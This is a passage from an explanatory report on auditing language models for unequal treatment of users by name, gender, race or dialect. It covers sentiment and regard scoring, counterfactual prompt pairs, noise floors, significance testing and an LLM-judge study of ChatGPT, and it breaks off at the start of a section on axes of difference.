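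VADER has a dictionary that gives each emotional word a positive or negative value, and rules that adjust the value for negation, capital letters and words like "very". It adds up the values to get a sum, s. The code in NLTK, a programming library for text analysis, then converts the sum into a compound score between −1 and 1:

compound = s / √(s² + 15)

Because s is a sum, longer texts tend to get more extreme scores. A sentence with s = 2 scores 2 / √19 = 0.46, while five equally warm sentences scored together give s = 10 and score 10 / √115 = 0.93. Scoring whole answers can therefore make a longer answer appear warmer only because it is longer. VADER's *About the Scoring* accordingly recommends the compound score for a given sentence, and VADER's *Features and Updates* describes splitting longer texts into sentences.

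The formula also makes the same change in s look bigger when s is near zero. Adding a word worth −2 lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.90 in a text with s = 10, but from 0.25 to −0.25 in a text with s = 1.

VADER scores also depend on subject matter. Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, used VADER to score short stories that convey an emotion without naming it, such as one in which a father finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. The median score was slightly positive for stories about rage (0.04) and grief (0.06), but negative for stories about admiration (−0.19) and amazement (−0.45). The sign was wrong for six of the eight emotions because VADER was responding to words such as "death", "block" and "approved". The stories are close to a worst case because a psychologist wrote them to contain no emotion words, but career advice seldom names emotions either. If a chatbot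 warns an immigrant about visa problems and discrimination, its answer could score as colder even if the warning is kind and useful.

Newer studies supplement VADER with language models and classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (2026), for example, compares it with both. These tools take context into account, but they also have limits. The trained classifier in Keeman's test could tell the emotional stories from neutral versions of the same scenes, but it named the right emotion only 5.2% of the time, against 82.5% for stories that contained emotion words.

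### Regard, for text about a group

A sentence can have positive sentiment and still make someone look bad. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) give the example "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", where XYZ stands for a member of some group. Another example, "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone", has negative sentiment but makes XYZ look good. The researchers therefore defined regard as how highly a text leads people to think of a group, and labelled the regard in each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

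Three people labelled each of 360 sentences, and their regard labels correlated at 0.80. VADER's scores correlated at 0.74 with the human sentiment labels but at only 0.61 with the regard labels, and at 0.54 for sentences about occupations. Sheng and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict regard, and it was right a little under 80% of the time. They trained it on only 212 sentences and used 30 for the final test, all generated by models from 2019 or earlier.

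That classifier became a standard tool, but its scores depend heavily on how the researcher samples the text. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) varied how many of the most likely next words GPT-2 could choose from, and the share of texts with negative regard for Asian people ranged from 16.5% to 36.8%. In a related test, changing a sampling setting reversed which group fared better, Christians or Muslims.

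Regard measures how a text portrays a group, so it is a tool for third-person fairness. A reply such as "You've earned this conversation" doesn't describe any group, so a regard score is little help in judging whether a user named Tom got a better answer than one named Amina.

More recent work replaces the single scale with three: valence (how positive a text is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much power it conveys). *REGARD* (2026), which is unrelated to the 2019 classifier of the same name, compared 19 models' descriptions of 500 targets on scales from 0 to 1. Average valence stayed between 0.61 and 0.76, while arousal ranged from 0.34 to 0.58, so a positive-to-negative score alone would have missed much of the variation. But the added scales are less reliable. In *VIBE* (2026), two language models that scored the same texts agreed closely on valence (correlation 0.95)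 but much less on dominance (0.57) and arousal (0.42).

### Explaining the same decision to different people

Veldanda's May 2026 study uses most of these tools together. It covers 80 scenarios in hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgment. Each scenario states the decision, and the model only has to explain it. The two versions of a scenario differ only in the person's gender, race, age or religion, or a combination of these, suggested mainly by the name. Five models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B) explained both versions, which gave 400 pairs. The gaps in the table are absolute, so they don't show which person got the higher score.

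| Measure | Average gap | Median gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words | 29.9 | 13.5 |
| Elaboration depth (clusters) | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| VADER score | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| HDS | 0.0096 | 0.0059 |
| Reading level (US school grades) | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| Specialist terms as a share of all words | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| Change in the explanation if the decision is reversed (0 = none) | 0.13 | 0.04 |

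All eight gaps are highly statistically significant, but this means very little, because an absolute gap can't be negative and any two texts that aren't identical push the average above zero. Veldanda tested the gaps against zero, without a baseline such as the gap between two names that suggest the same group. The effect sizes, which run from 0.46 to 0.86 and which Veldanda labels small to large, have the same flaw. Each is the average gap divided by the gap's standard deviation. If names had no effect and the signed differences followed a bell curve around zero, this ratio would be about 1.3.

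The HDS gap is also tiny in practical terms. An average of 0.0096 amounts to about one extra "may" per 100 words.

Signed differences, which record which group got more, are better evidence than absolute ones. Explanations about women were 17 words longer on average than those about men and had 1.25 more clusters. Explanations about Muslims were 14 words shorter on average than those about Christians and had 1.55 fewer clusters, though this comparison rests on only eight scenarios. The average differences by race and age were under three words. The average difference in sentiment was 0.04 or less in every comparison, so the large absolute gaps in VADER scores went in both directions and almost cancelled out.

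The average word gap was 74 for Qwen3 and 12.6 for Llama. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. The study capped outputs at 512 tokens (pieces of text) and deleted Qwen3's preliminary reasoning before scoring, so some of the explanations may be very short because the reasoning had used up the limit.

Veldanda also told Qwen3 and GPT-OSS to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain decisions equally well to everyone. Neither instruction significantly reduced the gaps in word count, sentiment or hedging. Veldanda suggests that the inequalities come from training and are too deeply ingrained for a prompt to fix. A simpler explanation is that much of the gaps is random variation, which an instruction to be fair wouldn't remove.

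### Persuading women and persuading men

*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, January 2026) found a pattern with a much clearer direction. The researchers gave 13 models 150 requests for persuasive messages, such as one asking a coworker to swap shifts, and described the recipient as either male or female. Another 150 requests asked for political arguments aimed at a male or female audience. The results for arguments cover only ten models because the other three refused too many of these requests. The user's identity never changed, so the study concerns how models write to other people on a user's behalf.

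A language-model judge compared the two texts in each pair, giving a score from −3 to 3 in each of 19 categories. It judged each pair twice, once in each order. The texts for women were generally more affectionate, polite, emotional and focused on the relationship, while those for men were more direct and more focused on logic, tasks and achievement. In messages inviting a sibling to learn a language with the user, Llama 3.3 wrote of "a game-changer for our careers" to a brother and "quality time together" to a sister. The same broad pattern appeared in all the models tested and, for GPT-5 mini, in 16 languages.

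The evidence from messages is stronger than the evidence from arguments. A request for an argument "targeting a female audience" is arguably an instruction to tailor the text, and Llama's arguments for women used the word "woman" 248 times, compared with 3 times in its arguments for men. Mentioning a female coworker who might swap a shift gives the model much less reason to change its approach.

Text length is unlikely to explain why the models wrote warmer texts for women and more direct texts for men. Extra words might make a text score higher on everything, but they wouldn't obviously change the two groups' texts in different ways. Length could still matter, because a longer text has more room for persuasive language and not all the models kept to the two or three sentences requested. Pauli and colleagues added up each model's average differences across the 19 categories, then checked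 whether models that wrote more had a larger total. The correlation was 0.12 for messages and 0.43 for arguments. Neither was statistically significant, but with 13 and 10 models, the test could easily miss a real relationship. It also compares models with one another, so finding out whether a model writes longer texts for women than for men would require comparing lengths within each pair.

### Do readers agree with the scores, and do they react?

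Pauli and colleagues had seven volunteers compare Llama 3.3's messages and eleven paid workers compare its arguments. On average, they found the texts for women warmer and those for men more practical, as the judge had. But they often disagreed about individual pairs. Their lowest agreement was 0.09, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such scores can support a claim about hundreds of texts but are weak evidence about any single one. Veldanda had no human ratings, so nobody knows whether readers would notice the gaps in those explanations.

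Readers do react to large differences. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, which used older models, longer explanations raised people's confidence. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34, a difference of 40 to 80 words, compared with Veldanda's median gap of 13.5. The experiments also used blunt hedges such as "I am not sure", which is far more noticeable than one extra "may".

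A change in confidence doesn't always change what people do. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Wording that matched the model's internal confidence helped them judge its answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. These experiments didn't compare demographic groups, and the questions had correct answers, so they are only a rough guide to what Amina would do with a hesitant answer about her pay.

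The people who rated Pauli and colleagues' texts also saw both versions side by side. Users see only their own answers, so Amina could get cooler advice than Tom for years and have no way of noticing.

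## How can an effect of identity be told from chance?

A single comparison of Amina's answer with Tom's doesn't show whether the name or chance made them differ. Researchers separate the two with a method that social scientists have long used to study employers.

### From résumés to prompts

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave half the résumés a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington. Résumés with White names got about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with African-American names got about one for every 15.

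Because names were assigned to the résumés at random, the two sets of résumés were alike on average in everything else. In earlier studies, researchers had sent pairs of actors to job interviews, but two actors are never quite alike, and the actors knew what the researchers were looking for.

Bertrand and Mullainathan took candidate names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively African-American in the records but which many people didn't perceive that way. A name can also suggest social class, so they used birth records to find how educated the mothers of children with each name were. The mothers' education had little relation to how many callbacks the name got.

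A counterfactual prompt pair applies the same idea to a language model with better control, because the two requests can be identical except for the name. An employer would notice the same résumé under two names, so the résumé experiment had to compare different résumés and rely on large numbers to average out the differences between them. A language model keeps nothing from one separate session to the next, so a researcher can send it the same request under both names as often as the budget allows.

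### The quantity to estimate

Let S be the score of an answer, such as its number of hedging words. E[S | x, A] is the expected score for prompt x with identity cue A, meaning the average over the whole response distribution. The effect of changing the cue from B to A is then

Δ = average over prompts x of ( E[S | x, A] − E[S | x, B] )

Because the difference keeps its sign, chance variation in both directions cancels out, unlike in the absolute gaps that Veldanda reported. But real effects can cancel too. If Amina's name makes the chatbot hedge more about pay and less about résumés, Δ may be zero even though the name affects both.

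Nobody can observe an expected score directly. Researchers estimate it by drawing k answers to each of n prompts with each cue, and the variance of their estimate of Δ is

(τ² + 2σ²/k) / n

Here τ² is the variance of the true effect across prompts, and σ² is the variance of repeated answers to one prompt (assumed equal for both cues). Extra answers per prompt shrink only the second term, while extra prompts shrink both. Suppose τ is 0.5, σ is 1 and a study can collect 600 answers per name. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 0.11 with 30 prompts and 20 answers to each, but 0.06 with 600 prompts and one answer to each. Repeated answers are still needed to measure the effect on a particular prompt, or how much the chatbot's answers vary on their own.

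### Choosing a cue

There are several ways to tell a chatbot that a user is, say, a Black man, although the formula treats "cue A" as a single thing. These cues differ in how realistic they are and in what other information they give the model.

| Cue | Realism | What else it may signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated identity ("I am a younger male immigrant professional") | Low when the fact has no bearing on the request | That the user wants tailored advice, or that the prompt is a test |
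| First name | High where the chatbot stores names | Class, age, religion, national origin |
| Dialect | High if real speakers wrote the text, lower if software translated it | Class, region, formality |
| Stored memory or earlier conversations | High for chatbots with a memory feature | Interests, needs, writing style |

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) treats a cue's realism as measurable by how often the cue occurs in real conversations with chatbots. The most realistic cues also tend to introduce the most differences besides identity. An earlier conversation, for example, brings in a topic, a length and a style, whereas the stated label "Black male" adds little else.

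The choice of cue used to signal a user's identity can reverse a study's conclusion. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave three models 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law. The prompts signalled race or gender through names, earlier conversations or a stated identity, and race also through dialect. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results about whether Black or White users did better. A study with only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about a third of the time.

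Part of the reason is that some cues barely signal race to a model. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 guess the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99% of the prompts that said the user was Black, between 9% and 36% of those with a typically Black name, about 10% of those in African American English, and under 2% of those with an earlier conversation by a Black user. But a cue can change a model's answers even if the model doesn't infer the user's race from it. The small open model OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. OLMo 2 was presumably reacting to the wording itself. People who write in that dialect get different answers either way, but a fix aimed at racial stereotypes might not help them.

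The models in this experiment could reply only with "yes", "no" or a salary, so the results may not carry over to tone or hedging. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) covers free text, using a factorial design that crosses dialect and stated identity with other factors.

Using many names per group reduces the influence of any one name's quirks. Tonneau and colleagues used lists of 200 names from three sources, and the lists produced almost identical changes in the answers despite having few names in common. A study that compares only Emily with Lakisha cannot separate the effect of the group from the effects of those two names.

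Facts about a user in a chatbot's memory can have smaller effects than researchers expect. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested whether models leave out information that a user needs for a decision. The researchers added a line to the memory saying that the user spoke English as a second language, left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia. They predicted that two of the models would then omit the information at least 10 percentage points more often. The largest increase was 8 points, for a Gemini model and a second-language speaker, and most were 5 points or less.

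### What identical requests leave out

Swapping names in otherwise identical requests misses any difference that arises from how people in different groups write or what they write about, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. It also works only for the first message of a conversation, because a different reply from the chatbot might have led the user to send a different next message.

Writing style can matter more than a name. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), Van Koevering and Field took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style used features linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we". The other used direct statements and "I". Requests in the first style drew plainer wording from most of the four models tested and less formal wording from GPT-4. When the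 researchers added an instruction to sign off with a man's or a woman's name, the name had virtually no effect.

The rewriting probably exaggerates the difference, because it puts several features into one request and people rated the rewritten prompts as somewhat less realistic than real ones. A plainer email may also be a better one. Still, a study that changed only the names would have found no difference.

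In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) placed real conversations before questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics, much as Kearney and colleagues had done. The topic of those conversations predicted the models' advice better than the user's demographic group did.

The average gap in answers between two groups of real users combines the effect of the identity cue on identical requests with the effect of the groups' different requests. Counterfactual prompt pairs measure only the effect of the cue. Comparing the answers real users receive captures both effects but can't separate them without further assumptions, because the requests differ in many ways at once.

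### The noise floor

The noise floor is the difference between repeated answers to the same prompt with the same identity cue. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Instability Floors* for a medical agent, a language model that works through a case in several steps. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times without changing anything and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions. The runs disagreed in 8.7% of comparisons overall, but the rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. Across six models, the average disagreement rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

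Researchers can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature zero, three of the four models that the team ran on its own machines never contradicted themselves. But a model hosted by an outside company still did, so researchers can't assume that temperature zero removes the variation.

Many audits report a flip rate, which is how often a decision changes when the identity cue changes. A flip rate means little without the noise floor, which is how often the decision changes when the input stays the same. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), two models that assessed call-centre staff had almost the same flip rate, 10.57% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10.88% for DeepSeek-R1. On unchanged inputs, Claude never changed its assessment, while DeepSeek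 did so 9% of the time, so most of DeepSeek's flips could be noise.

It is tempting to conclude that a flip rate at or below the noise floor shows fairness, but Bellibatlu and colleagues prove that it doesn't. If the probability of a "yes" is p with one cue and q with the other, and each prompt gets one answer per cue, then

expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

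The terms 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q) are the noise floors for the two cues. Identity adds only the square of its effect to their average, so a large effect can almost disappear in the flip rate. Suppose a chatbot includes a specific plan in 60% of its answers to Amina and 70% of its answers to Tom. The floors are 48% for Amina and 42% for Tom, which average 45%. The expected flip rate is 46%, so Amina's ten-point disadvantage adds only one point. A researcher who measured the floor only for Amina would find fewer flips than noise alone produces. The signed difference between 70% and 60% shows the full ten-point disadvantage.

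### When any change of wording changes the answer

Claude's noise floor in the call-centre test was zero, so random sampling can't explain its flips. Identity still may not have caused them, because the model might have reacted in the same way to any edit of the same size.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used 919 medical exam questions to compare the effect of changing a patient's gender with the effect of paraphrasing. Changing the gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed it 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

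They then re-examined an earlier study that had concluded that two Llama models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They matched each edit with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text, since heavier paraphrasing causes more flips. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for the smaller model and a single writing style, which used exclamations and words like "really". Comparing the edits only with repeated sampling would have made the models seem more sensitive. The edit had more effect than random sampling in 14 of 24 comparisons, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than a paraphrase's.

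A paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison too strict. Comparing flip rates also ignores the direction of changes, as described above. A paraphrase may push answers in random directions, while a change of gender pushes them all the same way. Yang and colleagues show this with short biographies of professors and nurses. Switching the gender changed a model's guess about the profession only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, but the model's probabilities moved consistently away from "professor" when the person became a woman.

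Results also depend on how the whole test is worded. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), Vladimirova and colleagues ran 22 versions of their prompts five times each. The choice of version explained more of the variation in bias scores than repeated sampling did, and in several categories it reversed the direction of the bias. An audit that uses only one template can't detect these effects.

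### Testing the difference

A paired permutation test shows how easily chance could produce an average difference. For example, a model might answer five requests, each once for Amina and once for Tom. If Amina's answers contain 2, 1, 3 and 2 more hedging words than Tom's on four requests, and 1 fewer on the fifth, the average difference is 1.4.

If the name has no effect, each difference could just as easily have gone the other way. So the researcher calculates the average for all 32 combinations of plus and minus signs. Six of the 32 averages are at least as far from zero as 1.4, so the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the name has no effect, is 6/32, or 0.19. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Five requests are too few to reach that threshold here, even though four of the differences go in the same direction. With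 20 requests in the same pattern, the p-value would be about 0.001.

Some requests attract more hedging than others, whoever sends them. Pairing removes that variation by taking the difference between groups within each request. The same logic applies to the content of long answers. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) introduces FiSCo, which compares answers claim by claim and tests whether they differ more between groups than within a group.

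A statistically significant difference can still be small. Neplenbroek and colleagues found many significant gaps in the salaries that models recommended to different groups. Even between the two groups furthest apart, the gaps averaged about $360 a year and never exceeded $571, while individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000. A standardised effect size, such as Cohen's d (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences), allows comparisons between studies, but dollars or words per answer are easier to judge.

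A study also needs enough data to detect the differences it measures. Statistical power is the probability of getting a significant result when the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With paired prompts, this takes roughly 7.85/d² pairs, where d is the mean difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. That is about 32 pairs for a d of 0.5 and about 200 for a d of 0.2.

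Rare events need far larger samples. To tell a refusal rate of 1% from one of 2% with 80% power at the 5% level, a study needs about 2,300 answers per group. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. By the same calculation, detecting the gap between one callback in 10 and one in 15 takes about 1,100 résumés per group, and Bertrand and Mullainathan sent more than twice that many. These figures assume that answers are independent, and 2,000 answers to the same 30 prompts contain less information than answers to 2,000 different prompts.

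A study that runs many tests is likely to find some differences by chance. If there are no real effects and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 100 tests will produce about five false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results the study declares significant.

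### Thirty career questions and eight identities

The February 2026 career-advice audit by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. They put 30 career questions to GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1-70B, each with eight stated identities that combined younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. Each model gave 240 answers, one for each question and identity, at a low temperature and in a fixed format of about 150 words.

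Neither GPT-4 nor LLaMA refused anyone. The clearest difference was in GPT-4's hedging, which averaged 0.40 for older US-born women and 0.73 for younger US-born men (p = 0.012, Cohen's d = 0.50). The gap in hedging between older US-born women and younger immigrant men was 0.37 (p = 0.033). LLaMA's answers to older immigrant women had a lower sentiment score than its answers to younger immigrant men (p = 0.047).

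A paired test across 30 prompts accounts for the random variation that comes from using one answer per prompt, because that variation adds to the spread of the 30 differences. The main problem is the number of tests. Eight identities make 28 pairs, and the researchers compared every pair on four measures (sentiment, hedging, politeness and negative tone) in two models. About 11 of those 224 comparisons would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The published tables give eight of the largest gaps, and three of those have p-values below 0.05.

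For one measure in one model, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. None of the reported p-values meets it. The correction is somewhat too strict because the 28 comparisons reuse the same eight sets of answers. A fairer test would shuffle the eight identity labels within each question thousands of times and record the largest of the 28 gaps each time. The researchers could run this test on their existing data.

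The gap is also small. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues define hedging as a rate per 100 words, so a gap of 0.33 would amount to half a hedging word in a 150-word reply. The true gap may be even smaller, because every hedging average they report is, after rounding, a whole number divided by 30, as one would expect if they had counted hedging words per reply instead of calculating a rate. If so, the 30 replies to older US-born women contained 12 hedging words and the 30 replies to younger US-born men contained 22, a difference of one word for every three replies.

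The same counts suggest that an effect of age is more worth investigating than an effect specific to young men. GPT-4 used 81 hedging words in its 120 replies to younger people and 57 in its 120 replies to older people, while the totals for men and women were closer (73 and 65). If each hedging word were an independent event, chance would produce an age gap that large about one time in twenty. But this comparison was chosen after seeing the results, and LLaMA's totals for younger and older people were almost identical (38 and 37).

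Even if a model gives no refusals in 30 answers for an identity, its true refusal rate for that identity could still be nearly 10%. Pooling all 240 of the model's answers lowers the upper limit to about 1.2%, but doesn't help compare the groups.

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues call their results exploratory and "hypothesis-generating", and they state that they didn't correct the p-values. Those terms fit the evidence better than "systematic", the word they use for the disparities in their abstract. A follow-up could test only the hedging difference, which would need no correction if the hypothesis were fixed in advance. Repeating all 28 comparisons would take about 63 prompts to detect a d of 0.5 at the corrected threshold. A follow-up should probably use more, because the largest of many gaps usually shrinks when measured again, and detecting a d of 0.25 would take about 250 prompts.

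### What a sound audit reports

A reader can judge an audit only if it reports the main comparison chosen in advance, the total number of tests, and the numbers of prompts, cues and repeated answers. It should give the result as a signed difference in understandable units, with its margin of error, and show the noise floor and the effect of a harmless paraphrase for comparison. An audit that finds no difference should also state how large a difference it could have missed.

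Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, come close to this standard. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, asking them to rate, rank or make decisions about invented job applicants, borrowers and patients. The applications differed only in the name, which was drawn from 40 pairs of first and last names. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. To check that their method could detect a bias, they added artificial disparities to the rankings of patients. The method measured a disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero.

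They also caught an error of their own. In one extra test with reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to do worse by 0.32 on the scoring scale, but the two groups had been paired with different applications. Comparing the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) sampled repeatedly and measured the noise floor, which is how much the answers vary by chance. Their models assessed patients in pain who differed only in stated race and sex, or only in name, with two names per group. They compared each patient's assessment with that of a White man on the same case and with the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's chance choices. In the larger of their two studies, which covered 24 configurations of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction.

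The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole margin of error lies within a range too small to matter. Finding no significant difference doesn't establish this, because it can simply mean there was too little data. Every difference in rated pain was within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence on strong painkillers was much weaker, and in their smaller study they couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. They had also not fixed their analyses in advance.

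Both studies concern third-person fairness and restrict the models to short, structured replies, so they don't establish whether GPT-4 hedges more with younger users. They suggest that an audit of one model can't replace audits of others. In the pain study, one configuration gave the same White male patient the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses, while another did so in 93%.

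## Can a language model judge whether answers are equally good?

Word counts and word lists don't measure whether Amina's advice is as useful as Tom's. Someone who reads both answers can form a view, but nobody can read a million pairs, and users may not want researchers to read their chats. In October 2024, Eloundou and colleagues addressed both problems in a study of user names in ChatGPT by using a second language model, GPT-4o, as the judge. OpenAI still evaluates new models with a fairness test that came from this study.

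### A million requests under new names

The researchers started with English requests that ChatGPT Plus subscribers sent in late 2023 and early January 2024. GPT-4o tried to sort about 11.4 million of these into 66 tasks, such as debugging code, writing a cover letter and planning a trip, but only 30% fitted any task. The final collection of 1.1 million requests included up to 20,000 for each task and a random sample of 100,000 chats of every kind.

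They kept only the first message of each chat, gave the user a new name and had the model answer again. They ran each request under two random names from each group. For gender, they used 30 of the most common American names, such as Ashley and Michael, each given almost entirely to girls or to boys. For race, they used 320 names, 40 each for Asian, Black, Hispanic and White women and men. They tested six models: the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, plus GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1-preview. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-4o mini.

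Much of the earlier research tested models on invented decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. To find out whether those prompts resemble real chats, Eloundou and colleagues mixed 18,900 of them with 18,900 chats and had a program sort the texts into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the two sources 99.7% of the time. The decision prompts covered only 70 scenarios and probably looked alike for that reason, which weakens the evidence that such prompts differ from real chats. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model which treats loan applicants equally also treats its users equally.

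To protect privacy, the researchers designed and debugged the method on two public collections of chats. Only the judge read the private chats, and it returned statistics and short descriptions. All the human checks therefore used public chats. The public and private requests overlapped a lot when mapped by similarity, which gives some reason to think that the checks carry over to the private chats.

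### Nine quality ratings and no gap

The study measured quality most directly. GPT-4o rated GPT-4o mini's answers to the 100,000 random chats from 1 to 5 on nine criteria: overall quality, relevance, accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness, tone and politeness, engagement, and ethical considerations. The averages for men's and women's names differed by less than 0.1% on every criterion. The largest difference between racial groups was 0.15%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The method also counts refusals, but the study's results section gives no refusal rates by group.

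With so many chats, the study would probably have detected a large average gap in the judge's ratings. It is less clear whether the ratings track quality, because the researchers never compared them with human ratings. Their human study covered only stereotypes and two features of style. The accuracy rating is especially doubtful because the judge had no answer key. If GPT-4o mini makes a mistake that GPT-4o would also make, the answer can still get a 5.

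The judge also rated each answer on its own, in whole numbers. Tom's and Amina's answers about asking for a raise could both get 4s for completeness and clarity, although most people who saw them together would prefer Tom's. A scale this coarse can detect a group that often gets bad answers, but it's much less suited to detecting one that often gets slightly worse ones.

Averages can also hide a few serious failures. If the average rating is about 4.5, a 0.1% difference is about 0.0045 points, the same as if one answer in 220 lost a full point. One pair from the public chats shows what such a loss might look like. A user asked what "RRSO" is. The answer to Stephanie correctly described an operation that removes the ovaries and fallopian tubes to lower the risk of cancer. The answer to Robert offered three unrelated guesses, including a radiation safety officer, which would badly serve a man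 whose wife is facing the operation. This single pair was picked from more than 100,000 because it was extreme, so it can't show that men generally get worse medical answers.

### The net stereotype rate

The second measurement compares two answers. The judge receives the request and both answers and picks one of three options: giving answer 1 to a woman and answer 2 to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would be. It isn't told which user got which answer. It rates each pair twice, once in each order, because a judge can favour whichever answer comes first.

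An earlier version told the judge who had received each answer. GPT-4o then labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. When the researchers swapped the groups, it often labelled the swapped pair harmful too, which is a contradiction. Hiding the groups reduced the problem, because the judge had to work out which group would stereotypically get each answer.

Some pairs will look like stereotypes by chance, as with the earlier request for "ECE" projects, which a model can read as education or engineering. Let p be the probability that a woman gets education projects and q the probability that a man does. If the judge labels every mismatched pair as a stereotype in one direction or the other, then

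forward rate = p(1 − q), where she gets education and he gets engineering

reverse rate = q(1 − p), where she gets engineering and he gets education

net rate = p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q

The pq terms cancel, so the net rate is simply the difference between the two probabilities.

| Women get education | Men get education | Forward | Reverse | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
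| 60% | 40% | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| 40% | 60% | 16% | 36% | −20% |

From the first row to the second, the flip rate (the sum of both directions) rises only from 50% to 52%, while the net rate rises from 0% to 20%. The published figure is the average net rate over many requests.

Subtracting the reverse rate also removes some of the judge's mistakes. If it flags harmless pairs at random, the false alarms fall equally in both directions and cancel on average. Missed stereotypes don't cancel, so a judge that detected only half of the mismatched pairs in the second row would report a net rate of 10%. False alarms also don't cancel when they follow a real difference between the groups. If women's names get simpler answers slightly more often, and the judge flags simple language as insulting to women, the net rate will rise even if most people see nothing harmful in those answers.

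### Where the stereotypes appeared

On random chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model, so forward stereotypes outnumbered reverse ones by at most about one in 1,000 pairs. The rate varied a lot by task and was highest for open-ended writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when it wrote stories, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task.

Chance explains little of this. Across the 66 tasks, the reverse rate for GPT-4o mini was about 10% of the forward rate, compared with 44% in the table's second row. So the flagged pairs probably came mostly from requests where the name strongly influenced the answer.

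The rates were about twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's Memory feature as when it was in Custom Instructions, a profile that users write themselves. Across tasks, the two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.94. One plausible explanation for the difference is that ChatGPT adds a note to the Custom Instructions profile, saying that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests and should go unmentioned unless it's directly related. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but if it's right, a developer could reduce the effect of names just by changing how the software presents them to the model.

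They also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards preferred answers. On 18 tasks and a random sample of chats, the stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times higher before reinforcement learning. Random variation cancels out of the net rate, so more erratic answers can't explain the difference. Eloundou and colleagues note, however, that other late changes to the models may have contributed to it.

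The judge's stereotype rates were generally lower for race than for gender, except in travel. The gender stereotypes it measured were largest among White-sounding names and smallest among Asian-sounding ones. The models may stereotype Asian women less, or they may fail to distinguish Asian women's names from Asian men's, since the lists include short names such as An and Ha for women and Dat and Loc for men.

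### Axes of difference

Neither the ratings nor the stereotype rate reveals how the answers differ. The third measurement is a search for descriptions of the difference, which the researchers call axes. It has four steps:

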